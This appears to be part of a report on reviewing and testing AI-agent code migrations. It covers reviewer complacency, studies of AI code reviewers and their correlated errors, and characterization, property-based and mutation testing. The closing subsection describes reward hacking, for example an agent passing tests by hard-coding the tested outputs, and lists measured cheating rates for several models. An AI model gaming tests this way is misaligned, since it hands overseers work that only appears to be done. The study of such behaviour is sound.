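In January 2025, reviewers in these projects approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of human-written ones. By June, the approval rate for agents' pull requests was about ten percentage points higher than the rate for human-written ones. The human rate did not rise in the same way, as it would have if reviewers had loosened their standards generally.

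Yu and colleagues think reviewers had got used to agents and were checking their code less. They point out that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut back most on comments. But reviewers who are happy with a change have less to say about it, so more approvals would mean fewer comments anyway. The agents also received updates during the year, so their code may have deserved more approvals. Yu and colleagues found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which counts against this explanation, although experience and date are hard to separate because everyone gains experience over time. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent.

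The study didn't measure defects, so it can't distinguish complacency from justified trust. The change in behaviour itself looks real, and other data show a similar decline in comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that by June 2026, human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on pull requests with detectable AI use, and to 46% on the rest. Since comments became much rarer on both kinds of pull request, trust in AI can't be the whole explanation. Larger changes, busier reviewers, and AI reviewers that took over routine comments would also lower the rate of human comments.

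These studies suggest that teams should worry less about reviewers trusting their first agent-written change too much, which is a small concern, than about reviewers becoming too trusting after many such changes. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and having someone take a second look after a long run of approvals. Both take little effort, but rotation can move a change away from the one person who knows the code.

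### Reviewers who do not know the system

Of the 873 programmers that Bacchelli and Bird surveyed, 91% said that unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback. They described that feedback as deeper and more likely to identify subtle defects. Some reviewers said that outside their own code they looked only for obvious bugs.

Those are opinions. Measurements are scarcer, and the closest thing to one is again the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, in which people found more faults, and found them faster, in code they had just produced with a chat model than in code they hadn't seen before. The familiar code was only a single function from the same session. Someone who has worked on a billing system for ten years knows far more about it, including what other programs expect from it, so the gap in real maintenance could be much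 larger.

The maintainers in METR's study had that kind of knowledge. They could tell that a patch broke something elsewhere or ignored a project convention, which an outsider would have had trouble doing. METR didn't give the same patches to competent programmers from outside the projects, so the study doesn't show how much the maintainers' knowledge helped. METR's staff had reviewed agents' work for an earlier study, but those changes were much larger, so the results aren't comparable.

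Most experiments don't test whether reviewers catch errors that depend on anything outside the diff. To keep each review under ten minutes, Khojah and colleagues removed the lines that depended on other files. This makes sense for an eye-tracking study, but it gave reviewers everything they needed to judge the code on one screen. In the late-fee port, the cross-checking program in accounts and the copied opening dates are both outside the diff. An experiment with self-contained files can't show how often reviewers catch errors of this kind, and there is little reason to think its results carry over to them.

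Reviewers who don't know the code may also fail to notice how little they understand. Spinellis argues that programming without AI exposes this gap, because someone who doesn't understand the code can't get the change to work. A reviewer doesn't face that obstacle when an agent's change already passes the tests. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how well they can explain everyday devices such as can openers, and Spinellis suspects that the same is true of code.

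Evidence from programming gives this some support. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment with 47 participants in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more confident that it was secure. The participants were writing code rather than reviewing it, and the experiment predates today's agents. The old check was also weaker than Spinellis makes it sound. An engineer could port the 1991 exemption by hand, line by line, and get it to work without learning what it was for.

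Bacchelli and Bird advised teams that want a review to find defects to include people who already know the code. They also advised spreading that knowledge widely, because if the author of a change is the only expert, no one else is suited to review it. The late-fee team can't follow the first part of this advice, but it could still send the port to someone in accounts who has never read the code and knows what should appear on the bills.

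## Can AI reviewers take the place of human ones?

AI reviewers already do a large share of code review. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, Copilot does more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, and more than 12,000 organisations run it automatically on every pull request. AI review costs so little that a team no longer has to leave code unreviewed.

An AI reviewer may miss faults. GitHub's reviewer makes no comment in 29% of its reviews, which the company presents as a way to avoid noise. When it doesn't comment, a team can't tell whether the code was right or the reviewer overlooked something.

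### How teams set up an AI reviewer

Teams usually run the reviewer in a separate session because they worry that a model will defend code it has just written. The evidence for this precaution is weak. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted five errors in each of 30 AI-written pieces of work, a third of which were Python code. The model that had written the work found 28.3% of the errors when it reviewed in the original session and 27.1% in a fresh one. The fresh session produced fewer false findings, but the overall difference was not significant. Song's records for these sessions are poor, and a fresh session takes almost no extra effort, so teams have little reason to stop using one.

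The reviewer also needs something to compare the code with. Teams typically provide the diff, the written request and the rest of the repository, and withhold the author's reasoning. More evidence doesn't always help. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes how a small model, Llama-8B, reviewed a patch to Django, a Python framework for building websites. The patch contained a check for true or false values, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to true, so 1 also passed the check. When the model had only the issue and the diff, it accepted the patch in all five votes. When it also had a packet of automatic warnings, it correctly rejected the patch, but with such packets it also rejected 75.5% of acceptable patches.

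A reviewer that can run code could test its suspicions, but it may not do so usefully. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports on a coding agent that reviewed 300 short programs with clear specifications. The agent accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones (18%). It ran commands in 171 reviews, all of which ended in rejection. In 168 of those, it first replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that.

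Some teams also tell the reviewer to assume that the change is wrong, as Sumner did for the Bun port. This should make the reviewer less agreeable, but it may also produce false alarms. The closest measurement comes from the same experiments, which compared a fuller prompt with a direct request for a verdict. With the fuller prompt, Claude Haiku rejected 7.8 percentage points more of the correct programs, and the stronger Claude Opus rejected 1.9 points more. False alarms do more harm when an agent acts on them automatically. Imbue (2026) describes how a cycle of AI review and repair can damage code that already worked.

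### Ninety patches that had passed their tests

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) provides the best evidence on current AI reviewers. The study uses 90 patches that agents wrote for real Django issues, all of which passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark METR used. The researchers classed 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct, based on stricter tests and a later check of every label. The 55 wrong patches are the kind a team most needs a reviewer to catch, because they pass ordinary tests.

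Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers, for a total of 810 reviews. The models had the issue, the repository and the patch, and they could run commands and write their own tests. They had no internet access and couldn't see the scoring tests, the official fix or the messages of the agent that wrote the patch. Their instructions were to reject a patch only if it left a requirement unmet or had a functional defect that mattered.

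| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
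| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

At every setting, the models accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. More effort helped, although the improvement for Sonnet was borderline. Going from low to medium effort, Opus caught 11 more wrong patches for an extra five cents per review. Going from medium to high, it caught only one more, while Sonnet caught six more and Haiku seven more. At low effort, some approvals involved almost no checking. Opus accepted 18 patches, six of them wrong, without any recorded reasoning.

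These figures may make the reviewers look worse than they were. The stricter tests come from Django's official fixes, and a test may check something the issue never asked for. Shen and colleagues had Opus judge whether this was so for each of the 55 wrong patches. It judged that the issue clearly required the tested behaviour for only six and did not require it for 32. The rest were unclear or had no failing test. Of the six clear cases, Opus at medium or high effort accepted one. That is encouraging, but with so few cases the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. Without those 32 patches, the data no longer clearly show that high effort beats low. No person checked Opus's judgements, so it may have excused its own mistakes.

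For a legacy system, this caveat is less reassuring than it sounds, because much of what people rely on is behaviour that nobody thought to request. The request to port the late-fee routine, for example, probably doesn't mention the cross-checking program in accounts, so a reviewer that judges the port only against that request could reasonably accept ordinary rounding.

The study also covers only one well-known public project. Given only the issue text, Opus could reproduce about two thirds of the lines changed in the official fixes, excluding lines that appeared in the issues, so it had evidently seen many of the fixes in training. This didn't seem to help it reject wrong patches. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches for issues whose fixes it fully recalled and 27% for those it recalled only in part. It may have accepted patches because they resembled the fix it remembered,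 or those issues may simply have been harder. Private code has no published fix to remember, so the rates there could differ. Shen also develops a tool that uses AI review to decide whether code may proceed, though these results do little to promote it.

### Faults that only a specialist would recognise

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) reports three small experiments that help explain which faults AI reviewers miss. Each experiment used five Python functions, each containing one planted bug, and each reviewer examined every function five times without a specification. The first used textbook mistakes, such as an off-by-one error in dividing a list into pages, and Claude caught all of them every time.

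The second experiment used bugs that break a professional convention. Claude still caught three of them every time, partly because the code contained hints. It caught a mistake about share dilution in four of five reviews, and never caught a bug that used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between two known points. That code was correct by ordinary programming standards, but bond traders use a different formula.

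The third experiment compared reviewers from several companies. These are the numbers of reviews, out of five, that caught each bug:

| Planted bug | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel times for jet and piston aircraft swapped | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong boundary for the gas industry's trading day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Code for an injury's external cause allowed as the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
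| Wrong order of weights in a ship number's check digit | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Error in an electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In all five reviews, Claude confidently presented the swapped times as the official aviation rule, which is worse than overlooking the fuel bug. A reviewer who knows nothing about aviation might have looked the rule up.

These experiments are far too small to give general detection rates. They involved 15 functions in total, and five reviews of the same function by the same model are not independent. Zietsman chose some of the bugs because they were obscure, and the models are older than the ones Shen and colleagues used. Written tests caught every bug, but the person who planted the bugs knew what to test for.

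The results still matter for legacy systems, because the models' training data could at least have covered aviation or medical coding, but it can't have included a company's unpublished rules. Zietsman points out that no public experiment can test this case, since publishing a rule could add it to future models' training data.

In a port, an AI reviewer can at least compare the new code with the old and may well notice that the late-fee routine now rounds fractions. But rounding is so common that the reviewer might take the change for an overdue correction.

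In the second experiment, the descriptions above the functions at first accidentally stated the conventions, so Claude could check the code against them. Zietsman had to remove these descriptions to test what the model knew by itself. One accurate sentence about the convention from someone in accounts might therefore improve a review of the late-fee port more than a stronger model would.

### What a second AI reviewer adds

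If one reviewer misses many faults, a team might add another. Suppose agents submit 1,000 patches that pass their tests, and 167 of these are wrong, the proportion Shen and colleagues calculated for Django. A reviewer that accepts 45% of wrong patches lets 75 through. Adding a second reviewer that also accepts 45% would reduce this to about 34 if its errors were unrelated to the first one's, but would leave it at 75 if it made exactly the same errors.

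Unrelated errors also mean more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 6% of the 833 correct patches, one reviewer causes about 50 false alarms, and two with unrelated errors cause about 97.

Real reviewers fall somewhere between these extremes. If each accepts a share *m* of the wrong patches and the correlation between their errors is *ρ* (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), the share that both accept is

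*m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

With *m* at 45% and *ρ* at 0.5, about 54 of the 167 wrong patches get through.

In the Django experiment, two models from one family often accepted the same wrong patches. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. They had 21 in common, compared with about 13 if their errors had been unrelated, which implies a correlation of about 0.57. Requiring Haiku's approval as well as Opus's would have reduced the number of wrong patches accepted by only a fifth, from 26 to 21. Some of this agreement may be sensible, since both models may have accepted patches whose supposed defect the issue didn't cover. Running the same model again could help even less. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of the Opus reviews at high effort, none of the verdicts changed.

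A second review seems to find more errors when it comes from another company's model, though this may be because that model is a better reviewer. In Song's experiment, two reviews by the model that wrote the work found a combined 42.7% of the planted errors. Replacing one of them with a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised the total to 56.7%, but two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as this mixed pair.

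Stone (2026), in *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, studied AI reviews of real work instead of planted errors. One software team had two to four models review each of 18 pieces of work, and a person then decided which findings were real. Of the 154 confirmed defects, 87 (56.5%) were each found by only one model. No model found more than about 64% of the defects in the work it reviewed.

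Stone's figures exaggerate how well the models complement each other. The list of defects consists almost entirely of what the models found, so it leaves out the defects they all missed. Stone also calculates that adding a second company's models would raise coverage from 33.6% to 57.1% of the defects. But most of the companies' models reviewed only part of the work, so some of this increase comes from work the first company's models didn't review.

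Agents from different companies can also make the same mistakes when they write code. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-launch program. This time, agents wrote it in three programming languages, and 48 versions passed an initial screening. On 429 of a million test inputs, at least two versions failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were unrelated. Many agents had calculated the circle that passes through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. The programs from 1986 also failed together more often than chance would predict, so the problem isn't unique to AI.

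Combining versions still helped. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer of three versions, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. However, more than half of all the individual failures came from one very bad version, and one bad version is much easier to outvote than a misunderstanding that several versions share.

Studies of other tasks have found similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. More accurate AI reviewers may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common.

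Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how sentences relate to one another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The panel was worth about two independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges on product data for online shops, found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. If the same held for code review, a second reviewer from the same family would leave about 56 of the 167 wrong patches undetected, and one from another family about 48. Neither task involved code, so these numbers are only illustrative.

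Large panels have a further problem, which *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) describes mathematically. Suppose a share *π* of the faults fools every model, and each model independently misses a share *α* of the rest. With *n* reviewers, the share that gets through is

*π* + (1 − *π*) × *α*ⁿ

Suppose 30% of the wrong patches fool every model, and each reviewer accepts 45% of the wrong patches overall. Two reviewers would let about 55 of the 167 wrong patches through, and five would still let 50 through. If the reviewers' errors were unrelated, five would let only three through. In a legacy system, the faults that fool every model include every fault that breaks an unwritten rule, and adding more AI reviewers won't catch those unless someone tells them the rule.

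### People working with AI critics

AI reviewers are not obviously worse than human ones. Opus caught 55% of the wrong Django patches, and the older estimate was that human review catches 60% of defects. But these figures come from different code and count different faults, so we can't tell from them which reviewer is better.

OpenAI made an early direct comparison before coding agents were common. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to point out problems in AI-written code. Evaluators preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review the code. The models also reported bugs that didn't exist.

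Contractors working with the models caught about as many bugs as the models did alone, but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. The contractors helped more by dismissing false alarms than by finding extra bugs. A maintainer might have contributed more, because a contractor has no special knowledge of the code or what depends on it.

Later evidence from working teams suggests that people and models miss different things. A reader commenting on LWN (2026), a news site for Linux developers, reported that an AI reviewer called Sashiko caught about half of a set of bugs that human reviewers had missed and developers later fixed. This report is second-hand, but it is a good reason to use an AI reviewer alongside people. Another reader objected that the figure doesn't account for the reviewer's mistaken comments or any new bugs that developers introduce when they act on those comments.

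DoorDash, a delivery company, tested its own AI reviewer on 105 cases. The system pairs a "scout" model with a separate reviewing model, and together they found 53.6% of the problems, weighted by severity. A single model without a scout found 30.7%, but it was a different model, so the gap can't be attributed to the scout alone. Even the better system missed nearly half of the problems by this measure, leaving them for people or tests to catch.

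A person can also learn more from an AI review by reading the comments as well as the verdict. In the Django experiment, models accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews the comments described the defect that made the patch wrong. Opus at high effort rejected 30 of the 55 wrong patches and described the defect in 14 of the 25 it accepted. Someone who read all its comments would have had a reason to look more closely at 44 of the 55, or 80%.

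This estimate is optimistic. Opus and Sonnet, two of the models being tested, classified the feedback. Shen and colleagues also didn't count how often accepted reviews of correct patches raised similar concerns, so a reader might have to sort through many harmless remarks to find the important ones. Zhong and colleagues found that people often add only one short comment after an AI review, so a team can't assume that anyone reads the feedback carefully.

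A team that counts the AI's approval automatically loses this information. For the late-fee port, the most useful result might be an approval with a remark that the new routine rounds fees and the old one did not. The model can't determine whether that matters, but the team could then ask the accounts department.

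## How can a change be tested when nobody wrote down what the system should do?

To test the late-fee port, a team needs an input, such as a balance of $101.00, and the correct fee to compare the result with. Choosing a balance is easy, but nobody at the company can say for certain what the fee on it should be.

A test oracle is whatever determines whether a program's output is right. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Eistv, 2026) defines the oracle problem as determining the correct expected outcome for a test, and calls it a major bottleneck in automated testing. For new software, the oracle can be a specification or a customer who knows what they want. The late-fee team has only the old program, which will produce an answer for any balance, whether or not that answer is right. The team's tests can therefore show that the new routine behaves like the old one, but not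 that either is correct.

### Why the old program's faults matter

A migration usually needs to match the old program's behaviour, because people and other programs have adapted to what it actually does. Engineers call this Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, who observed that once a system has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, regardless of what its makers promised.

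If the company's contracts call for ordinary rounding, the old routine is wrong and has undercharged about half of its late customers by a cent for decades. But if it were corrected, its results would no longer match those of the cross-checking program in accounts. One of Bun's regressions, the crash on text files with an odd number of bytes, came from the loss of a similar quirk.

A team can still fix such faults, but fixing them is easier in a separate change after the port. If the port also fixes faults, every difference between the old and new outputs could be a correction or a mistake, and somebody has to work out which.

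If anyone has a written requirement, it can serve as a second oracle. Ma and Eistv took ten real bugs from a Java library, wrote a business requirement for each by hand, and asked five AI models to write a check for the right answer from the requirement alone. The models' checks agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program under test, though the results varied a lot between bugs and models. A model given only the rule that late customers pay 1.5% of the unpaid balance would probably write a check that rounds to the nearest cent and exempts nobody. That check would be a poor test of the port, but its disagreements with the old program would show the team the two rules that nobody wrote down.

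### Recording what the program does

Michael Feathers described characterization tests in his book *Working Effectively with Legacy Code* (2004). To write one, the team first needs a place where it can feed in an input and capture all the output. If the late-fee routine takes a balance and an opening date and returns a fee, a test can call it directly.

Old code is often harder to test in isolation. In a Fortran example from Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents*, a routine that calculates gas densities takes no arguments. It reads its inputs from memory shared by the whole program and writes its results back there, so a test has to set up that memory beforehand and inspect it afterwards. A team that can't isolate a routine can record the output of a larger unit instead, such as the file of bills that a whole billing run produces. This takes less knowledge of the code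 and catches side effects, but it makes a difference in output harder to trace to its cause.

Next, the team records the outputs. For a single test, Feathers starts with an expected result that is certainly wrong, such as a fee of $0.00 on a balance of $101.00. The test fails, and the failure message gives the actual fee, $1.51. The programmer copies that figure into the test, which now passes and will fail if the fee changes. A script can do the same for thousands of inputs, without anyone having to work out what the fees should be.

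Some outputs vary from run to run, which would make a correct port fail the comparison. A bill may carry today's date or a random reference number, or list accounts in whatever order the database returned them. The team can set the clock to a fixed date, start the random number generator from a fixed value and sort lists before comparing them. Running the old program twice on the same inputs and comparing the outputs will expose most of the remaining variation. The team should exclude as little as possible from the comparison, because anything it excludes can change without anyone noticing.

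After the port, the team runs the same inputs through the new routine and examines each difference.

### Which inputs expose a fault

Characterization tests store the old program's outputs. A differential test instead runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and compares the results. Kling used this method when he moved part of the Ladybird browser to Rust. As long as the old program still runs, a team can test as many inputs as its computing time allows.

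The choice of inputs matters more than their number. These are the fees from the old routine and from two faulty ports:

| Balance | Account opened | Old routine | Port that rounds | Port without the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100.00 | 2005 | $1.50 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| $200.00 | 2005 | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| $101.00 | 2005 | $1.51 | $1.52 | $1.51 |
| $100.00 | 31 December 1990 | $0.00 | $0.00 | $1.50 |
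| $101.00 | 1 January 1991 | $1.51 | $1.52 | $1.51 |

A tester would naturally start with balances of $100.00 and $200.00, and both faulty ports pass with those balances. At $101.00 the exact fee is $1.515, so rounding gives $1.52 and cutting off the fraction of a cent gives $1.51. A balance of $103.00 would be a worse choice because its exact fee is $1.545, and some programming languages round an exact half to the nearest even digit. That gives $1.54, the same as cutting off the fraction.

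A program can also generate the inputs. If it draws balances at random to the cent, each has a 50% chance of exposing the rounding, and the chance that ten all fail to expose it is about one in a thousand.

Random inputs are less reliable for detecting the loss of the exemption. A generator that picks only opening dates after 2000 will never reveal it, however long it runs. Real accounts are better, but if only one in 500 late-paying accounts was opened before 1991, a random sample of 1,000 late bills would still include none of those accounts about 14% of the time. A tester who has seen the cutoff date in the code needs only two inputs, one from each side of it.

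If the new platform has stored the wrong opening dates, testing the ported routine with hand-picked dates won't reveal the error, because the routine still returns $0.00 when given a date in 1989. To catch it, the test has to take the account of a real customer who joined in 1989 and run the bill in both systems, using the original record in the old one and the copied record in the new one. The new bill will then show a fee that the old bill doesn't.

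### Properties that hold whatever the answer is

A property-based test checks a statement that should be true of every output, so it doesn't need the exact answer. For the late fee, a team might write:

- the fee is never negative
- on the same account, a larger balance never produces a smaller fee
- the fee is never more than 1.5% of the balance

The old routine satisfies all of these. The port that rounds satisfies the first two, but it charges a fee of $1.52 on $101.00, which is more than 1.5%.

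Tools such as Hypothesis, for Python, generate the inputs and then reduce a failing one to a simpler one that still fails. Here the smallest failing input is a balance of 34 cents, on which the old routine charges nothing and the new one charges a cent. Agents can use these tools too. *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026), which derives properties from specifications, recommends that an agent generate 1,000 examples per test and asks it to include the minimal failing input in each bug report.

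A property can be useful even when it is false. "Every late account with a balance of at least a dollar pays a fee" seems safe, but if the team tests it on the old program before the port, it will fail for an account opened before 1991. The team then learns about the exemption while there is still time to ask about it. However, somebody has to think of the property, and people think most easily of weak ones. For example, "fees are never negative" holds for almost any program that calculates fees, including a wrong one.

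### Testing the tests

Branch coverage measures how many of the possible outcomes of a program's decisions the tests exercise, so it is good at revealing untested rules. If no test uses an account opened before 1991, a coverage report will show that the code exempting those accounts never ran. The team also learns from the report that the exemption exists.

Full coverage can still be misleading. The late-fee routine has only one decision, whether the account is exempt. Tests of $100.00 and $200.00 on an account from 2005, plus $100.00 on an account from 1989, cover both outcomes. All three tests pass on the port that rounds. Coverage doesn't measure whether they check rounding, because rounding isn't a decision.

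Mutation testing fills much of this gap. As *Test vs Mutant* (2026) describes the classical method, developers make small changes to the code, run the tests on each altered version and calculate the share that cause a failure, called the mutation score. With the three tests above, the result for four planted faults would be:

| Planted fault | Do the three tests catch it? |
|---|---|
| Charge 1.6% instead of 1.5% | Yes |
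| Remove the exemption | Yes |
| Round instead of cutting off | No |
| Exempt accounts opened before 1992, not 1991 | No |

The score is 50% despite full branch coverage. One more test, with a balance of $101.00 on an account opened in 1991, would catch both remaining faults.

Few real test suites would catch every planted change, partly because some changes don't affect any output and so no test can catch them. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, generated 60,780 altered versions of functions from three large Python projects. Of the versions that could be tested, the projects' own tests caught 59% in SciPy, 54% in Qiskit and 16% in pandas. The researchers chose changes that the existing tests didn't fully cover, so the tests would probably catch a larger share of changes across each whole project. Still, these projects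 are well maintained, and a neglected billing system is unlikely to have stronger tests.

Feedback from planted faults can also improve tests. *RM-RF* (2026) describes a system at Meta that used AI to plant faults and write tests to catch them. Engineers accepted more than 70% of its tests. Many of those tests ran no new lines of code but caught more planted faults, so a team that judged them by line coverage would have rejected them.

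A model can also deliberately look for gaps in the tests. Kiele (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, gave a model the existing tests and asked it for a fault that would pass them. On two collections of small programming problems, 88% and 79% of the model's faults passed the basic tests but failed a larger set. A legacy system has no larger set to confirm that a fault is real, but the faulty version can be compared with the old program instead.

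A team with little time can run a cruder check. *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) advises teams to run their tests on the original program to confirm that they pass, and then on deliberately broken code to confirm that they fail. Anthropic also offers a plugin that automates much of this process. According to *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026), the plugin compares the old and new programs on identical inputs, adds edge cases, plants defects to check the tests, and gives a verdict of "proven", "partly proven" or "not proven".

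"Proven" is too strong for a comparison on selected inputs. The plugin also allows declared tolerances for calculations with decimal fractions, because the last digits can vary between languages and machines. Tolerances make sense for physics, but a tolerance of one cent would hide the late-fee fault.

### When an AI writes the tests

Most teams will want a model to write the tests, because it can write hundreds in minutes. But a model given only the code often treats whatever the code does as intended. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) gives an example from a Java library. A function should return true when two pieces of text have the same contents, but a faulty version returned false if Java stored the two texts in different ways. A model given the correct version wrote a test that required true for two copies of "abc",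 but when given the faulty version, it wrote a test that required false.

Charoosaei and colleagues measured how often this happens if developers accept such tests without checking them. They used planted faults from 145 pull requests in the three Python projects, keeping those that the projects' own tests missed but another test could catch. For each fault, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, wrote a test from the faulty code. The researchers then ran the test on both the faulty and the correct code.

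| What the AI-written test did | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passed only if the fault was there | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passed either way | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Failed either way | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In every project, tests that enforced the faulty behavior were at least 3.5 times as common as tests that caught the fault. Ordinary tools would do even worse, because they discard any test that fails on the current code, including those that catch a fault in it. The researchers kept the failing tests only to count them.

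Between 83% and 91% of the bad tests still passed only with the fault in place at the end of the project histories that the researchers replayed. When someone finally fixes such a fault, the test fails, and the developer has to work out whether the fix or the test is wrong. The experiment used artificial faults and a model that was not a strong one, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents, but even a stronger model can't tell a company's unwritten rule from a mistake.

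Other measurements depend heavily on what information the model is given. Charoosaei and colleagues cite a study in which fault detection fell from 25% to about 14% when models wrote the tests from faulty code. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), a model received a description of each bug and the patch that fixed it. Its tests caught 20 of 29 real Python bugs, while the projects' existing human-written tests caught five. The paper notes that this comparison is uneven because the people who wrote the existing tests didn't know about the bugs. The result does show that AI is good at writing a test for a fault that someone has already found.

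*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that a plain-language description of the intended behaviour improved fault detection, but that people still had to check the expected results. The study deliberately used faults that were hard to detect.

High coverage is not a good reason to trust AI-written tests either. Zhao and colleagues examined 101,123 tests that 11 models wrote for 318 Java functions with known bugs. When the models had seen correct code, the models whose tests covered more branches also tended to catch more bugs (a correlation of 0.86). But among test sets from the same model, the correlation was typically below 0.2, and when the models had seen the buggy code, it was weak both across models and within each one. The number of tests made little difference. Coverage therefore tells a team that uses one model little about whether its tests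 will catch real bugs.

When a model ports a program, it should write the tests first, from the old code. Tests written from the old late-fee routine will record that fractions get cut off, which is the behavior the team wants for now, even if it was originally a mistake. If the model writes the tests from the port instead, they may record ordinary rounding, and the port will pass them even though it calculates some fees differently.

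After the migration, the same tests can become a burden. If a later maintainer corrects the rounding, a test will fail. Whoever writes the test should therefore note in its name or a comment that it records the old system's behaviour, which nobody has confirmed is right.

### Two migrations without a ready-made test suite

The AI company Mistral helped a European energy operator move 40,000 lines of Fortran 77 to C++. The program, a reservoir simulator, had no test suite or central documentation. Before letting agents translate anything, Mistral's engineers built a system that saved the Fortran program's state at chosen points and loaded those records into tests of the C++ version. The two versions had to agree on the final results and on intermediate values that the client's reservoir engineers considered critical. In one example, the Fortran program recorded a gas density of 42.71834, and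 the new module had to match it.

Intermediate values make a fault much easier to locate, since a wrong final result could come from anywhere in 40,000 lines. But choosing them took people who understood the physics. The operator had lost much of the programmers' knowledge, but its engineers still knew what the program calculates. For the late-fee team, the closest equivalent to those engineers is the accounts department.

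The migration needed more than matching numbers to succeed. In the first attempt, agents worked on their own for a week, one for each Fortran routine. The resulting code worked, but it was essentially Fortran in C++ syntax, with the shared memory and tangled jumps intact. In the second, agents split up the planning, coding, testing and reviewing. They wrote better code but eventually got stuck on bugs. In the third, a person ran the agents module by module and stepped in when they stalled. Behavioural tests don't measure how clear code is, so a team that hopes to understand its system better after a port has to check clarity separately.

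Mike Krieger, who co-leads Anthropic's Labs group, ported an internal tool from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote a small script that ran seven real-world scenarios on both versions and compared the results. Krieger treated any change in behaviour as a bug. He ran the whole migration three times, improved the instructions after each attempt, and threw away the first two ports.

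Once all seven scenarios passed, Claude designed its own tests of the whole program. It ran them overnight and fixed what broke, four nights in a row. This caught small faults that, according to Anthropic, no list of scenarios would have predicted. A final check compared the output of every command with the original program's.

Seven scenarios are very few for a program of this size, and the faults that turned up at night show that passing them was not enough. Anthropic counts the regressions that surfaced after the Bun port but gives no count for this port. An internal tool is also an easier case, because its users can complain directly to the colleague who ported it.

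Anthropic concludes that a team without a test suite can have Claude build one, since the original code is the "ground truth". But those tests will cover only the behaviour that somebody thinks to run. A list of seven scenarios for the billing system would certainly include a customer who pays late, but probably not one who opened an account in 1989, unless someone had first checked which parts of the old code the scenarios never reached.

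### Agents that pass the tests without doing the task

So far, this section has considered only honest mistakes. An AI system can also earn a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded, which researchers call "reward hacking." For example, an agent could port the late-fee routine as a table of the tested balances and their recorded fees. The port would pass every characterization test and fail on almost any other bill.

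In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the average share of runs in which an agent cheated across 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives further rates.

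| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
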